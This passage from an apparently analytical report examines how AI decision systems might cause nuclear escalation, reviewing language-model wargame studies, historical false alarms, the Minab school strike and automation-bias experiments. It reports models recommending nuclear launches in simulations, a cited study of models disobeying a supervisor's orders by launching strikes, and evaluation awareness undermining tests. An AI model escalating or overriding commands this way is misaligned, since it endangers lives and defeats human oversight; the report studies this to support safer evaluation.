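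A rate per game also sounds more extreme than the same data expressed per decision. Payne lists 28 actions at the tactical level or above before a game's final turn. The final turns can add at most 42, since there were 21 games with two players each, so the total is at most 70. It is at least 32, because the models reached that level in 32 of their 42 appearances. So between 5% and 11% of the roughly 658 decisions were at that level. With about 31 decisions per game, a 10% chance per decision would produce at least one such action in 96% of games, if the decisions were independent.

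### The same model in two other tests

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used single questions instead of games. Two experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and eight models recommended what a named state should do. The escalation questions offered five options: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The researchers turned the scenarios into 9,514 prompts by changing the state and adding sentences. They gave each prompt to each model five times, for about 380,000 answers.

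The share of escalation answers in which a model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Picking options at random would give 40%. Nuclear use alone made up less than 2% of every model's answers. GPT-5.2 chose it in under 0.01% of answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Claude gave 29,580 answers, but they covered only 76 scenarios, so by the zero-failure bound, up to about 4% of similar scenarios could still lead it to recommend a nuclear strike.

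A single answer is a poor guide to what a model will recommend next time. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts, and for 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Consistency also doesn't imply caution, since the most consistent model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of cases.

The share of nuclear options also depended on the acting state. Averaged over the models, it was about 10% for the United States and 31% for North Korea. Jensen and colleagues don't call this a bias, because states have different nuclear doctrines and some of the difference may be appropriate. Adding two sentences, one about a threat to the state's survival and one suggesting a strategic nuclear strike, raised the share by eight percentage points for DeepSeek and by four for GPT-5.2 and GLM. The other five models showed no significant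 change.

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, got very different answers from some of the same models. Nine models advised Alpha, a country with nuclear weapons, in the last round of a board game against Beta, which has none. Launching wins the game immediately, and Beta cannot retaliate. The first nine rounds are fixed, so each run requires just one decision. Alpha is losing in one version, level in another and far ahead in the third, where it would win without launching. Each model played each version 30 times in each of four languages (English, Japanese, French and Portuguese), for 3,240 runs in total.

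GPT-5.2 launched in at least 93% of runs in every version and every language. For some other models, the language made a large difference. When Alpha was far ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. When the sides were level, its rate fell from 93% in English to 17% in Japanese, but when Alpha was losing, it fell only from 97% to 90%. Gemini 3.1 Pro also launched less often in Japanese than in English when Alpha was far ahead (13% against 53%), but it launched every time in French and Portuguese.

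Claude Opus 4.6 had translated the prompts from English, so slight differences in wording might explain some of this. Touchent therefore kept the prompt in English and told Claude Sonnet which language to reason in. In the version where Alpha is far ahead, Sonnet launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and in 37% when told to reason in Japanese. Without the instruction it had launched in 40% of runs, so testers risk changing the result just by telling a model to do all its analysis in English.

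The table compares the three model families that appear in all three studies. The first column gives the share of appearances in a game, and the other columns give the share of single decisions.

| Model family | Tactical nuclear level or above, Payne | Nuclear use recommended, Jensen and colleagues | Launches in English when far ahead, Touchent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | under 0.01% | 100% |
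| Claude Sonnet (4, 4.5 and 4.6) | 86% | 0% | 40% |
| Gemini (3 Flash, 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash) | 79% | 1.9% | 79% |

The Claude and Gemini versions differ between studies, but GPT-5.2 has the same name in all three. An official who saw only the benchmark would think GPT-5.2 almost never recommends a nuclear strike, while one who saw only the board game would think it almost always does. Claude reached the nuclear level most often and GPT-5.2 least often in the first study, but the reverse was true in the board game.

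### Earlier games

In 2024, researchers had published similar findings about older models. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes a game by Rivera and colleagues in which copies of one model led eight countries through a 14-day crisis, choosing from 27 actions. All five models escalated, sometimes suddenly. GPT-4-Base, the only one not trained on human ratings of its answers, escalated most. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts. Shrivastava and colleagues found that rewording a crisis prompt, or running the same prompt again, changed the models' decisions.

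The benchmark shows that the newer models still give unstable answers. It is hard to tell whether they escalate more or less than the older ones. Nuclear strikes were rare in the game by Rivera and colleagues and common in Payne's, but the games differ in their rules, options and number of players. Testing old and new models in the same game would settle the question. Even the 2026 results are becoming outdated, because Claude Sonnet 4 is several versions older than the Claude Fable 5.2 that peralice tested.

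### From a game to a crisis

The models may have been playing to win a game. Touchent chose the board game partly because several models refused to answer when asked directly about using nuclear weapons. The prompt describes an academic simulation in which Alpha's leaders expect to win, and it doesn't mention civilians. In one run, GPT-5.2 justified a launch partly by noting, correctly, that the game did not penalize it. This is weak evidence of what the model would recommend if it believed that people would die. Evaluation awareness creates this problem for every simulated crisis.

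In Payne's games, one reason Claude gave for attacking was that "the scenario explicitly states this opportunity may not come again". Payne treats this kind of reasoning as support for a theory about how rising powers behave, but Claude may just have been following its briefing.

The designers also decide how often force succeeds. Touchent deliberately made launching the winning move in every version, to see which models would hold back anyway. Payne's rules reward whichever side escalates further, and no option leads to a negotiated peace that counts as a success for both. Conceding loses ground, so a model that never concedes may just be playing the game well. The rules also treat a threat of strategic nuclear attack as a much milder threat until someone has used a nuclear weapon, which gives a player a reason to use one.

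Payne argues that the setting did not dictate the outcome, because models playing under the same rules behaved differently. GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns without a strike, while Claude, playing itself, reached the nuclear level and finished the game in seven turns. This shows that the models themselves affect the outcome, but not how much they would affect it in a crisis with different incentives.

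The overall rate also depends on the mix of scenarios. GPT-5.2's rate is 64% because it reached the nuclear level in one of its six appearances without a deadline and all eight with a deadline. If only one crisis in ten had a deadline, the same behaviour would give an overall rate of 25%, and if nine in ten had one, the rate would be 92%. Nobody chose the share of deadline games to match real crises, and it isn't clear what would count as a deadline in a real crisis.

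Small changes to the prompt can have a similar effect. Elbaum and Panter reran the 2024 game with a small open model, Mistral-7B, ten times per setting. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are, cut its average escalation score by 48%. Asking the model to write down its thoughts on ways to de-escalate cut the score by 57%, even though the request added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800. Nuclear actions fell from about six in ten games to none.

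The paper concludes that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. The result does show that an operator can reduce escalation with little effort, at least in this game. But seeing no nuclear action in ten games is compatible with a rate of up to 26% per game. And if 50 carefully chosen words can halve the escalation score, careless wording might raise it, and in a crisis the operator has limited control over what frightened officers type.

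The list of options also matters. The benchmark offers one way to hold back and four ways to escalate, and leaves out asking for more information, consulting allies and sending a private message. Jensen and colleagues checked this by adding "None of the above" to a sample of questions. The models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers. Across all topics, they proposed 40 alternatives, only one of which had a nuclear element. Most of the alternatives were close to a listed option with conditions attached, so the list was not badly wrong. For a warning system, though, "wait for the second radar" could be the most important recommendation, and a test that leaves it out can't measure how often the system would make it.

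A nuclear strike in a game isn't always a catastrophic action either, because the operator may have intended it. A model told that success requires nuclear action is following its instructions when it takes that action. To count catastrophic actions, testers would have to tell the system what its government wants to avoid, and then see whether the system does it anyway.

None of the three 2026 studies has human players for comparison. If experienced officers also used nuclear weapons in most of Payne's games, the rules would be the most likely explanation, but if they almost never did, the models would look much worse. Playing the same games with officers would cost far more than running the models again, but would help an operator more than another thousand games between models.

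Militaries may also use systems that behave unlike any of the tested models. A ministry could train a model on its own doctrine, connect it to classified data or stop it from refusing questions about nuclear strikes. Any of these changes might make the model more or less likely to escalate. Jensen and colleagues recommend evaluating each system as configured, with its own prompts, documents and tools.

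### What a game can still establish

Comparisons between simulated crises can be valid even when the absolute rates aren't. When Touchent changed only the language Claude was told to reason in, the board game's artificial rules stayed the same, so they can't explain the difference between 93% and 37%. An operator could use games the same way to compare two versions of a system, or two prompts.

Such a comparison still depends on its setting. Using Japanese made Claude Sonnet much more restrained when Alpha was far ahead but barely changed its behaviour when Alpha was losing, and it had no such effect on GPT-5.2. The operator would need to repeat the comparison in several kinds of crisis, and should be suspicious if the ranking of the systems changes between them, as it does in the table.

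A simulated crisis can also disprove a promise about how a system will behave. Suppose a contractor says that its system would never recommend a nuclear strike by a state that is already winning against an enemy that can't strike back. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended such a strike in 12 of 30 English runs. If the contractor's system did the same, the promise would be false, however artificial the simulation. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes simulations in which models disobeyed a supervisor's commands by launching nuclear strikes. This is a serious objection to relying on an order as the only safeguard.

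The operator then has to consider whether the conditions that produced the failure could occur in use. A nuclear warning system is unlikely to face an enemy that can't retaliate, but much more likely to face a deadline, a losing position and a report that the other side is about to strike. Nothing in GPT-5.2's almost clean benchmark record suggested what it did in Payne's deadline games, so an operator should include such conditions in its tests even if it can't say how common they are.

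### What wargames can measure

Like any repeated test, a wargame can measure q(x), the chance of a catastrophic action, for a fixed scenario and configuration. It can also show how much q(x) changes when the tester adds a deadline, changes the language or removes an option, and how often the system contradicts itself when given the same prompt twice. Because the game continues after each decision, it can show whether two systems tend to provoke each other, which separate questions cannot show. If officers take part, it can give a rough estimate of how many bad recommendations they catch.

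A wargame can't measure D(x), the frequency of each situation in a real crisis, so it can't give an overall escalation probability. The operator can still calculate that probability under different assumptions, such as what share of crises have a deadline, and report the whole range. For GPT-5.2 in Payne's games, the range would run from 17% if no crisis had a deadline to 100% if every crisis did. These figures don't account for the small number of games or for any difference between a game and a war.

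## Can real wars, false alarms and near misses supply the missing data?

A wargame's designer decides how often a crisis has a deadline or a silent hotline, so an operator might hope to find the real frequencies in crises and false alarms that actually happened. Missile warning systems are the obvious place to look, because they have run since the early 1960s and have falsely reported nuclear attacks several times. Their failures show what confusing data looks like to the officers who have to act on it, but not how often a learned system would fail, because none of the systems described below used machine learning.

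### Three imaginary attacks

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a large Soviet attack. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled America's bombers and land-based missiles. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) describes how NORAD sent up ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off without the president. Officers checked whether the warning satellites had seen any launches. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, they had no confirmation after six minutes, and leaders decided against retaliation.

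GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), written by Congress's auditors, found that the missiles came from a simulation whose test data had entered the live warning computers. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. But after four months of investigation, NORAD's commander told the Air Force that his staff could not reproduce the failure and did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it (Hartinger, 1980).

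Earlier tests would therefore probably not have revealed this exact fault. The general danger was easier to see, because engineers were testing software on the computers that watched for real attacks. GAO considered such failures preventable, and NORAD moved the testing to a separate site for $16 million. The Soviet Union had already had a similar accident in January 1978. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) recounts that a commander showing a radar site to a party official ran the combat computer in training mode without telling headquarters. The General Staff received a warning of a Chinese missile attack, which a command centre cancelled about seven minutes before the supposed impact.

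The second American alarm came at 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, when Strategic Air Command's screens showed two missiles coming from submarines, and then more eighteen seconds later. The US Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, adds that the Pentagon's screens later showed 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly all landed already. Bomber crews started their engines, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific.

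Officers at every command post concluded within minutes that the data was wrong. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) gives the officers' reasons: the satellites and radars showed nothing, the numbers didn't follow the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different attacks.

NORAD tested its communication lines by constantly sending messages in the format of an attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A faulty chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route and showed no missiles. Engineers added a software check after the alarm, but three days later the same fault recurred despite the check, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

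A tester who had changed one digit in an outgoing message would have discovered that no software compared the message with the original data, although no test could have predicted the day the chip would fail. GAO blamed insufficient checks on outgoing messages and judged this failure preventable too.

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite system Oko reported a missile launch from the United States, followed by four more. According to Chatham House, the computer gave the warning its highest reliability rating. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, and his crew had no radar data to support the warning. The crew found no malfunction in the equipment or software, but could not see any launches in the satellite's images. Petrov doubted that the United States would start a war with five missiles and knew that the new system was unreliable. He reported the warning as a false alarm, although he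 later said he had put the odds of that at 50/50.

Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000, *False alarm, nuclear danger*) think the satellite detected sunlight reflected from high clouds over a missile base in Montana. Near the autumn equinox, the sun, the base and the satellite could line up so that clouds reflected sunlight toward the satellite. The designers had chosen a shallow viewing angle to keep out background light, but in this rare alignment that angle made the reflection much stronger.

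Oko had formally entered service in December 1982, so this was its first autumn equinox in operation. Thousands of successful tests at other times of year would not have revealed the problem, and a simulator would have reproduced it only if someone had thought to include such reflections. Of the three failures, this one most resembles what an operator should fear from a learned system, because sunlight, clouds and a satellite are all ordinary but the software could not handle the combination.

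Satellite data helped officers reject false warnings in 1979 and 1980, but in 1983 the satellites produced the false warning. Each time, the officers had some evidence that did not come through the faulty component. A decision system that merges satellite, radar and intelligence data into one estimate could hide that evidence from them. If the screens in June 1980 had shown only "attack probability 70%", nobody could have noticed that the radars were detecting no missiles. An operator who installs such a system should keep the separate displays for each source.

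Experts still disagree about how dangerous these alarms were. Chatham House believes the 1983 alarm could very easily have led to nuclear war. Podvig considers the danger "somewhat exaggerated", because Soviet plans called for waiting to launch until nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory. Before that, the leadership would at most have sent a preliminary command, which allows a later launch order to get through.

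### How alarms become a yearly probability

Hart and Goldwater counted how often American alarms led to each level of conference between January 1979 and June 1980. Duty officers held 3,703 routine conferences about sensor readings and other events, and another 147 about possible threats to North America. They brought in more senior officials to assess a threat four times. They never called the final level of conference, which would have included the president.

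This resembles the ladder in multilevel splitting, where a tester multiplies the chances of passing from each step to the next. There is plenty of data on the lower steps but none on the last two, calling the president and launching missiles.

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, built a model of this kind for the United States and Russia. It covers wars in which one country wrongly concludes that it is under attack and launches what it believes is a counterattack. In simplified form,

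yearly rate = alarms per year × share of time in crisis × chance that an alarm reaches the leaders unresolved × chance that they launch

They do a similar calculation for calm periods and add the two. In calm periods, an alarm normally needs support from both satellites and radar before it reaches the leaders. In a crisis, one kind of sensor is enough if nobody can explain the alarm in time. The main inputs are as follows.

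| Input | Value | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Possible threats that officers evaluate, per year | 43 to 255 | American counts, 1977–1983 |
| Serious alarms, per year | 0 or 2 | American counts, 1977–1983 |
| Chance that a crisis begins, per year | 0 to 6%, most likely 2% | One to three crises in 50 years |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | Cuban missile crisis |
| Chance that leaders launch in a calm period | 1 in 3 on average | One alarm, in 1995 |
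| Chance that leaders launch in a crisis | 1 in 2 on average | No cases |

The chance that an alarm is still unexplained when leaders must decide is e^(−w/y), where w is the time available for a decision and y is the average time needed to resolve an alarm. If resolving an alarm takes 3.5 minutes on average and leaders have 16 minutes, about 1% of alarms remain unexplained. For an apparent attack from a submarine near the coast, w may be close to zero, in which case almost every alarm remains unexplained.

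The crisis alarms would be clustered. At the average rate of 143 alarms a year, each country would have about eight during a three-week crisis, perhaps after decades without any crisis alarms. If leaders had an independent 10% chance of acting on each alarm, eight alarms would give a 57% chance of a launch.

Barrett and colleagues estimate the risk of inadvertent war at about 2% a year on average, with a median of 0.9%. Their 90% range runs from 0.02% to 7%, a factor of 350. Assuming leaders would never launch in a calm period, the average falls to 1% and the range becomes 0.001% to 5%, a factor of 5,000. The largest sources of uncertainty include the decision time, the number of serious alarms, whether the apparent attack comes from a submarine or from land, and the chance that leaders launch.

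The model is more useful for comparing policies. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the median risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.3%, because leaders would have more time to resolve an alarm. This comparison depends less on the exact chance of a launch, since both estimates use the same one.

That chance is also the weakest input. Barrett and colleagues have no cases from a crisis, so they treat every value from 0 to 100% as equally plausible, which gives an average of one half. Littlewood and Strigini called this kind of flat prior unrealistic for software. For calm periods, one alarm that didn't lead to a launch lowers the average to a third.

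Even that one case is doubtful. In January 1995, Russian radar detected a Norwegian research rocket, and President Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase to talk to military leaders. Podvig finds that the circumstances strongly suggest he hadn't. If Yeltsin never had to decide whether to launch, there are no cases from calm periods either, and the average chance of a launch, estimated by the same method, goes back up to one half.

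Under this method, reducing the number of false alarms also lowers the estimated risk by less than one would expect, because fewer past alarms mean less evidence that officers can be trusted to stop them. If an operator installed a better warning system and it raised only one serious alarm in 20 years, the operator's officers would have had only one chance to show that they could recognise a false alarm.

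### What the clean years allow

Nobody has launched a nuclear weapon by accident or in response to a false alarm since 1945. The zero-failure bound for those 81 years still allows a risk of nearly 4% a year. It assumes that the years are independent and equally dangerous, although in the first few only one country had nuclear weapons and no country had missiles that could cross an ocean. Barrett and colleagues assume that current launch procedures date from about 1975, which leaves fewer years to count.

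The escalation probability is a chance per crisis, and there have been far fewer crises than years.

| What counts as one test | Clean tests | Highest risk still compatible with them |
|---|---|---|
| A year since 1945 | 81 | 3.6% per year |
| A year since 1975 | 51 | 5.7% per year |
| A crisis between Washington and Moscow, if there have been three | 3 | 63% per crisis |
| The same, if only the Cuban missile crisis counts | 1 | 95% per crisis |

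None of those crises tested a learned decision system, so even the last two rows are about people and older machines.

Another problem with the near-miss records is that they exist only because no alarm ended in war. Somebody caught every alarm in the archives, so a historian who calculated the catch rate from them would get 100% whatever the true rate was. The same bias affects the bound on the yearly risk. If the true risk were 3.6% a year, only 5% of possible histories would go 81 years without an accidental war. But if such a war left a tenth as many people to study the past, about a third of all the people studying it, across those histories, would find no accidental war. Finding none would be much less surprising to them, and therefore much weaker evidence of safety.

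This correction is disputable, because it depends on how one counts observers who might have existed. It also matters only for very destructive wars. An accidental launch of one missile would leave nearly everyone alive to record it, so the absence of such launches is better evidence than the absence of very destructive wars.

Governments also control which records historians can read. In his memo, Brown promised Carter that the Pentagon would be "brutally honest internally" but make its repairs with "a minimum of publicity". The memo also described an earlier false alarm, on 28 May 1980, that was missing from the public record until the National Security Archive published the memo in 2012. The Soviet alarm of 1983 became public only in the 1990s. Podvig is fairly confident that the most serious Soviet incidents are now known, but he found almost no documents about them and relied mainly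 on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories.

Even a famous incident can be hard to date. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, received a night-time call that the National Security Archive links to the alarm of November 1979 but Kimball (2019) dates to June 1980.

The American numbers are old as well. As of 2013, Barrett and colleagues knew of no alarm rates that NORAD had released since the mid-1980s. Before June 1980, NORAD did not record how often its equipment transmitted false data, though its spokesmen guessed two or three times a year. About four years after the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* reported that false events were still occurring. NORAD was by then planning to replace the computers behind those alarms, so the counts from 1977 to 1983 come from equipment that it expected to retire within a few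 years.

Old alarms may be more useful as test cases than as statistics. An operator could give a decision system the fluctuating missile counts of June 1980, or the five apparent launches without radar confirmation that Petrov faced, and see whether it recommends waiting. A language model's training data probably includes accounts of Petrov, and the model may recognise the story, so the testers would need to change the details. For example, the false launches could come from several bases, or the radar could fail at the same moment.

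### What recent wars could add

Conventional wars give an operator far more recent data. Rosen and Anderson-Samways mention growing use of AI decision support in Gaza, Ukraine and the American war against Iran. The most closely examined failure happened on that last war's first day, 28 February 2026, when an American strike hit an elementary school in Minab. Agahi puts the dead at more than 150, including at least 123 children.

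The Pentagon has not published its investigation, and most of what is known comes from officials who spoke to Bloomberg. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises their account. Despite the headline, the officials gave overreliance on AI as only one of the causes, along with flawed intelligence, outdated images and staffing cuts.

A Chinese summary, 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), describes how the error went uncorrected. American intelligence had classified the site as military years earlier. Commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. Analysts noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some staff at Central Command, which directed the operation, expected Palantir's intelligence platform, Maven, to flag outdated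 information. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence.

This is useful evidence about m, the chance that no human stops a bad action. The officers relied on the software to catch old data, but its maker considered that somebody else's job. An exercise with planted errors might miss this problem, because the director usually plants errors that the officers could find in the information they have. At Minab, the correction was in a database that the officers may never have opened.

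The role of the software is less clear. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site as a target. David Petraeus, a retired general, believes a human made the final decision. Both may be true, but we still wouldn't know how closely anyone checked the recommendation.

Outsiders have little chance of finding out. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that members of Congress were asking for the findings in July, and the findings were still unpublished in late October. None of these accounts describes what information Maven logs. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to keep readable records of how such systems reach their recommendations, and to name one person accountable for each engagement that uses them.

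The military itself is in a better position, if it kept the right records. To calculate an error rate, it would need to know how many targets the system proposed, how many the officers rejected and how many turned out to be wrong. If it investigates only the strikes that cause a scandal, such as Minab or the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, it will have a list of errors but not the total number of decisions. Auditors could estimate the rate from a random sample of approved targets, although thirty targets from the same outdated list would provide much less evidence than thirty independent ones.

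A targeting error rate doesn't measure the probability of escalation. Investigators can establish afterwards that a building was a school, but not what Iran would have done if the United States had chosen a different target. A system could identify every building correctly and still recommend a strike that brings another country into the war. Most strikes on misidentified targets don't widen a war, though one that kills a nuclear power's soldiers might.

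The logs could still improve several of the estimates discussed so far. They would show how many questions officers ask in a real war (N), how often they overrule the system, and how late or contradictory the incoming reports are. The operator could also replay the recorded inputs through each new version of the system, as OpenAI did with its users' conversations, and have officers compare the recommendations. Replaying inputs from the war against Iran would test the new version on real wartime reports, but it would not show what the system would recommend if the enemy had nuclear missiles and seemed about to use them.

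## Do commanders trust reliability that nobody has measured?

Stanislav Petrov doubted the missile launches his computer reported in 1983 partly because he knew the warning system was new and unreliable. Officers who have watched a decision system recognise test launches and faulty sensors thousands of times over six quiet years don't have that reason for doubt. They may take its record as evidence of how it will perform in a crisis.

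Some of this trust is reasonable. Suppose an officer initially considers three possibilities equally likely: the system is bad at everything, good only at routine work, or good at both routine work and crises. The quiet years rule out the first, because a system that was bad at everything would have made obvious mistakes. The other two would both produce a clean record, so they remain equally likely. The officer's confidence in the system's crisis judgement should therefore rise from one third to one half and stay there, however long the quiet period lasts.

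Automation bias can push trust beyond that point. People may follow a wrong recommendation, or fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more of these errors when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

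Officers also have good reason to check a reliable system less often. If a system makes one mistake in 10,000 routine outputs and each check takes five minutes, finding a mistake takes more than 800 hours of checking on average. If the same system is wrong once in ten outputs during a crisis, finding a mistake would take only about 50 minutes, but by then the officer may have lost the habit of checking.

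An impressive exercise can build trust in the same way. Breaking Defense (2026) describes a US Air Force experiment in which the best of several AI tools drew up plans faster and with fewer errors than military professionals. That is a good reason to use the tool for similar planning, but it is little evidence of what the tool would recommend in a nuclear crisis.

Commanders have less time in a war for whatever checking remains. Georgia Tech (2026) cites a Washington Post report that the US military, partly thanks to AI, struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its attack on Iran. That is an average of one every 86 seconds. Ten teams working around the clock would have had about 14 minutes per target, although planners may have reviewed many of the targets before the war. Critics at a hearing in Washington warned that AI targeting may move too fast for humans to authenticate the targets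 (Oliverio, 2026).

There may also be fewer people to notice when something is wrong. Kahn and colleagues note that an American unit using the Maven system needed only 20 people to match a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq.

### What a lapse in checking costs

If officers catch only 50% of the system's errors instead of 90%, the chance that an error is carried out rises fivefold, from 10% to 50%. With the invented figures used earlier, the yearly risk rises from 0.02% to 0.1%.

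An improved system can therefore be more dangerous than the one it replaces. Suppose a new version makes half as many errors, but officers trust it so much more that they catch only 50% of its errors instead of 90%. The risk of an uncaught error is then two and a half times as high as before.

Officers can also miss errors without becoming careless, because the same false data may mislead both them and the system. Suppose they catch 90% of errors when the system misreads good data, but only 10% when the data itself is false. In peacetime, false data might cause 5% of the system's errors, so the officers would miss

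0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 90% = 14%

In a crisis, jamming and decoys might raise the share of errors caused by false data to 80%. The officers would then miss

0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 90% = 74%

The chance of missing an error has risen more than fivefold, although the officers are just as careful as before. Adding a second officer with the same catch rates would reduce that chance only to about 65%, because that officer would see the same decoys.

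The strike on the school in Minab may be a real case of commanders trusting reliability that nobody had measured. CIGI's *AI at War* partly attributes the strike to a rushed process that left little room for human oversight. But if the officers and the software both relied on an old classification of the building, more time to review that record would not have helped.

### Patriot and Aegis

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares how the US Army has used its Patriot air defence system with how the US Navy has used its own, Aegis. Both systems can identify aircraft and missiles, and can either recommend targets for a human to engage or fire on their own unless a human stops them.

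During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries misclassified and shot down two coalition aircraft, killing three people. In some of the war's friendly-fire incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode, which requires human approval to fire, and a human confirmed the wrong target.

The Army had encouraged its crews to trust the system. Its 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default because a ballistic missile leaves very little time for a decision. That is a good reason to automate defense against ballistic missiles, but a weaker one when many friendly aircraft are flying. Training consisted largely of rote drills, and the Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War had added to the crews' confidence. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, blamed a series of human and machine failures. Kahn and colleagues report that the board found the Patriot's operating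 philosophy, displays and software poorly suited to the mission.

The Navy gives its sailors a larger role. Several of them normally help identify a radar contact, and a 1991 training manual warns that the equipment for telling friend from enemy may malfunction. But in 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, which used Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian boats at the time, reported a descending military aircraft.

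This comparison can't show which approach is safer without data on how often each system's crews faced a similar decision and got it right. The 1991 manual is also weak evidence of what the Navy had taught the Vincennes crew three years earlier. But the two cases show that people can fail by accepting a wrong output or by rejecting a correct one. Rejecting a machine's output that deserves acceptance is called algorithm aversion.

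The formula for yearly risk counts only catastrophic actions that start with the system, so it leaves out errors like the one made on the Vincennes. If a warning system correctly identifies a research rocket but frightened officers insist it is a missile, p is zero for that decision, even though the officers could still start a war.

### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Researchers have tried to measure both kinds of error in experiments. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged from an aircraft's shape whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer. In most of these rounds, after answering, they received advice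 described as coming from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

They changed it 23% of the time. The predicted rate after advice from AI was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. The survey described some advisers as having "undergone extensive testing and training" and others as still being tested. Describing an AI adviser as extensively tested and trained, rather than still being tested, raised the rate by only 1.7 percentage points.

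Changing an answer isn't always a mistake, though. The advice was right about half the time, and participants had correctly identified only 53% of the aircraft during practice, barely better than guessing. People who can't do a task well themselves have good reason to listen to an adviser who may do it better.

Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy in 2025 and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The study counted switches to a right answer separately from switches to a wrong one. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0% of the time.

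These percentages include rounds in which the advice was correct. An operator needs to know what happens when the system is wrong, and in those rounds the adjusted rates were 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the public. These rates leave out people who had already misidentified the aircraft when the algorithm gave the same wrong answer. The study doesn't count them as biased because they had no reason to switch, but they didn't stop the error either. If participants were as accurate in the rounds with wrong advice as during practice, and kept every answer that the algorithm confirmed, the results would be roughly as follows.

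| When the algorithm was wrong | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Participant was already wrong | 48% | 23% |
| Participant was right but switched | 18% | 8% |
| Total errors not stopped | 66% | 31% |

On these assumptions, the cadets would have stopped 69% of the algorithm's errors rather than 92%. They still did much better than the public, but 25 of the 35 percentage points between the groups come from being better at recognising aircraft, and only ten from resisting bad advice.

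The study also reports algorithm aversion in about 45% of rounds for both groups. That figure probably includes many rounds in which participants already had the right answer and kept it. The advice was correct in only about half of the rounds, so participants would otherwise have rejected roughly nine in ten pieces of correct advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's own answer.

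Unlike the public, the cadets responded to the description of testing, and switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-calibrated trust. But the advice was right or wrong at random under both descriptions, so the cadets could not use the description to judge its accuracy. Giving weight to tests is generally sensible, but an officer who does so will also trust a system that did well on tests unlike a real crisis.

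### Soldiers who preferred human intelligence

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, used a more realistic task. They built a replica of an AI system used in military targeting and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments, according to the abstract quoted in *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026). University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* says the researchers wanted to know whether soldiers would defer to AI because it seems objective, or avoid it because of its limitations and the difficulty of holding anyone accountable for its errors.

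In one study, participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from an AI system, especially when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports no evidence of automation bias in this setting, but stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

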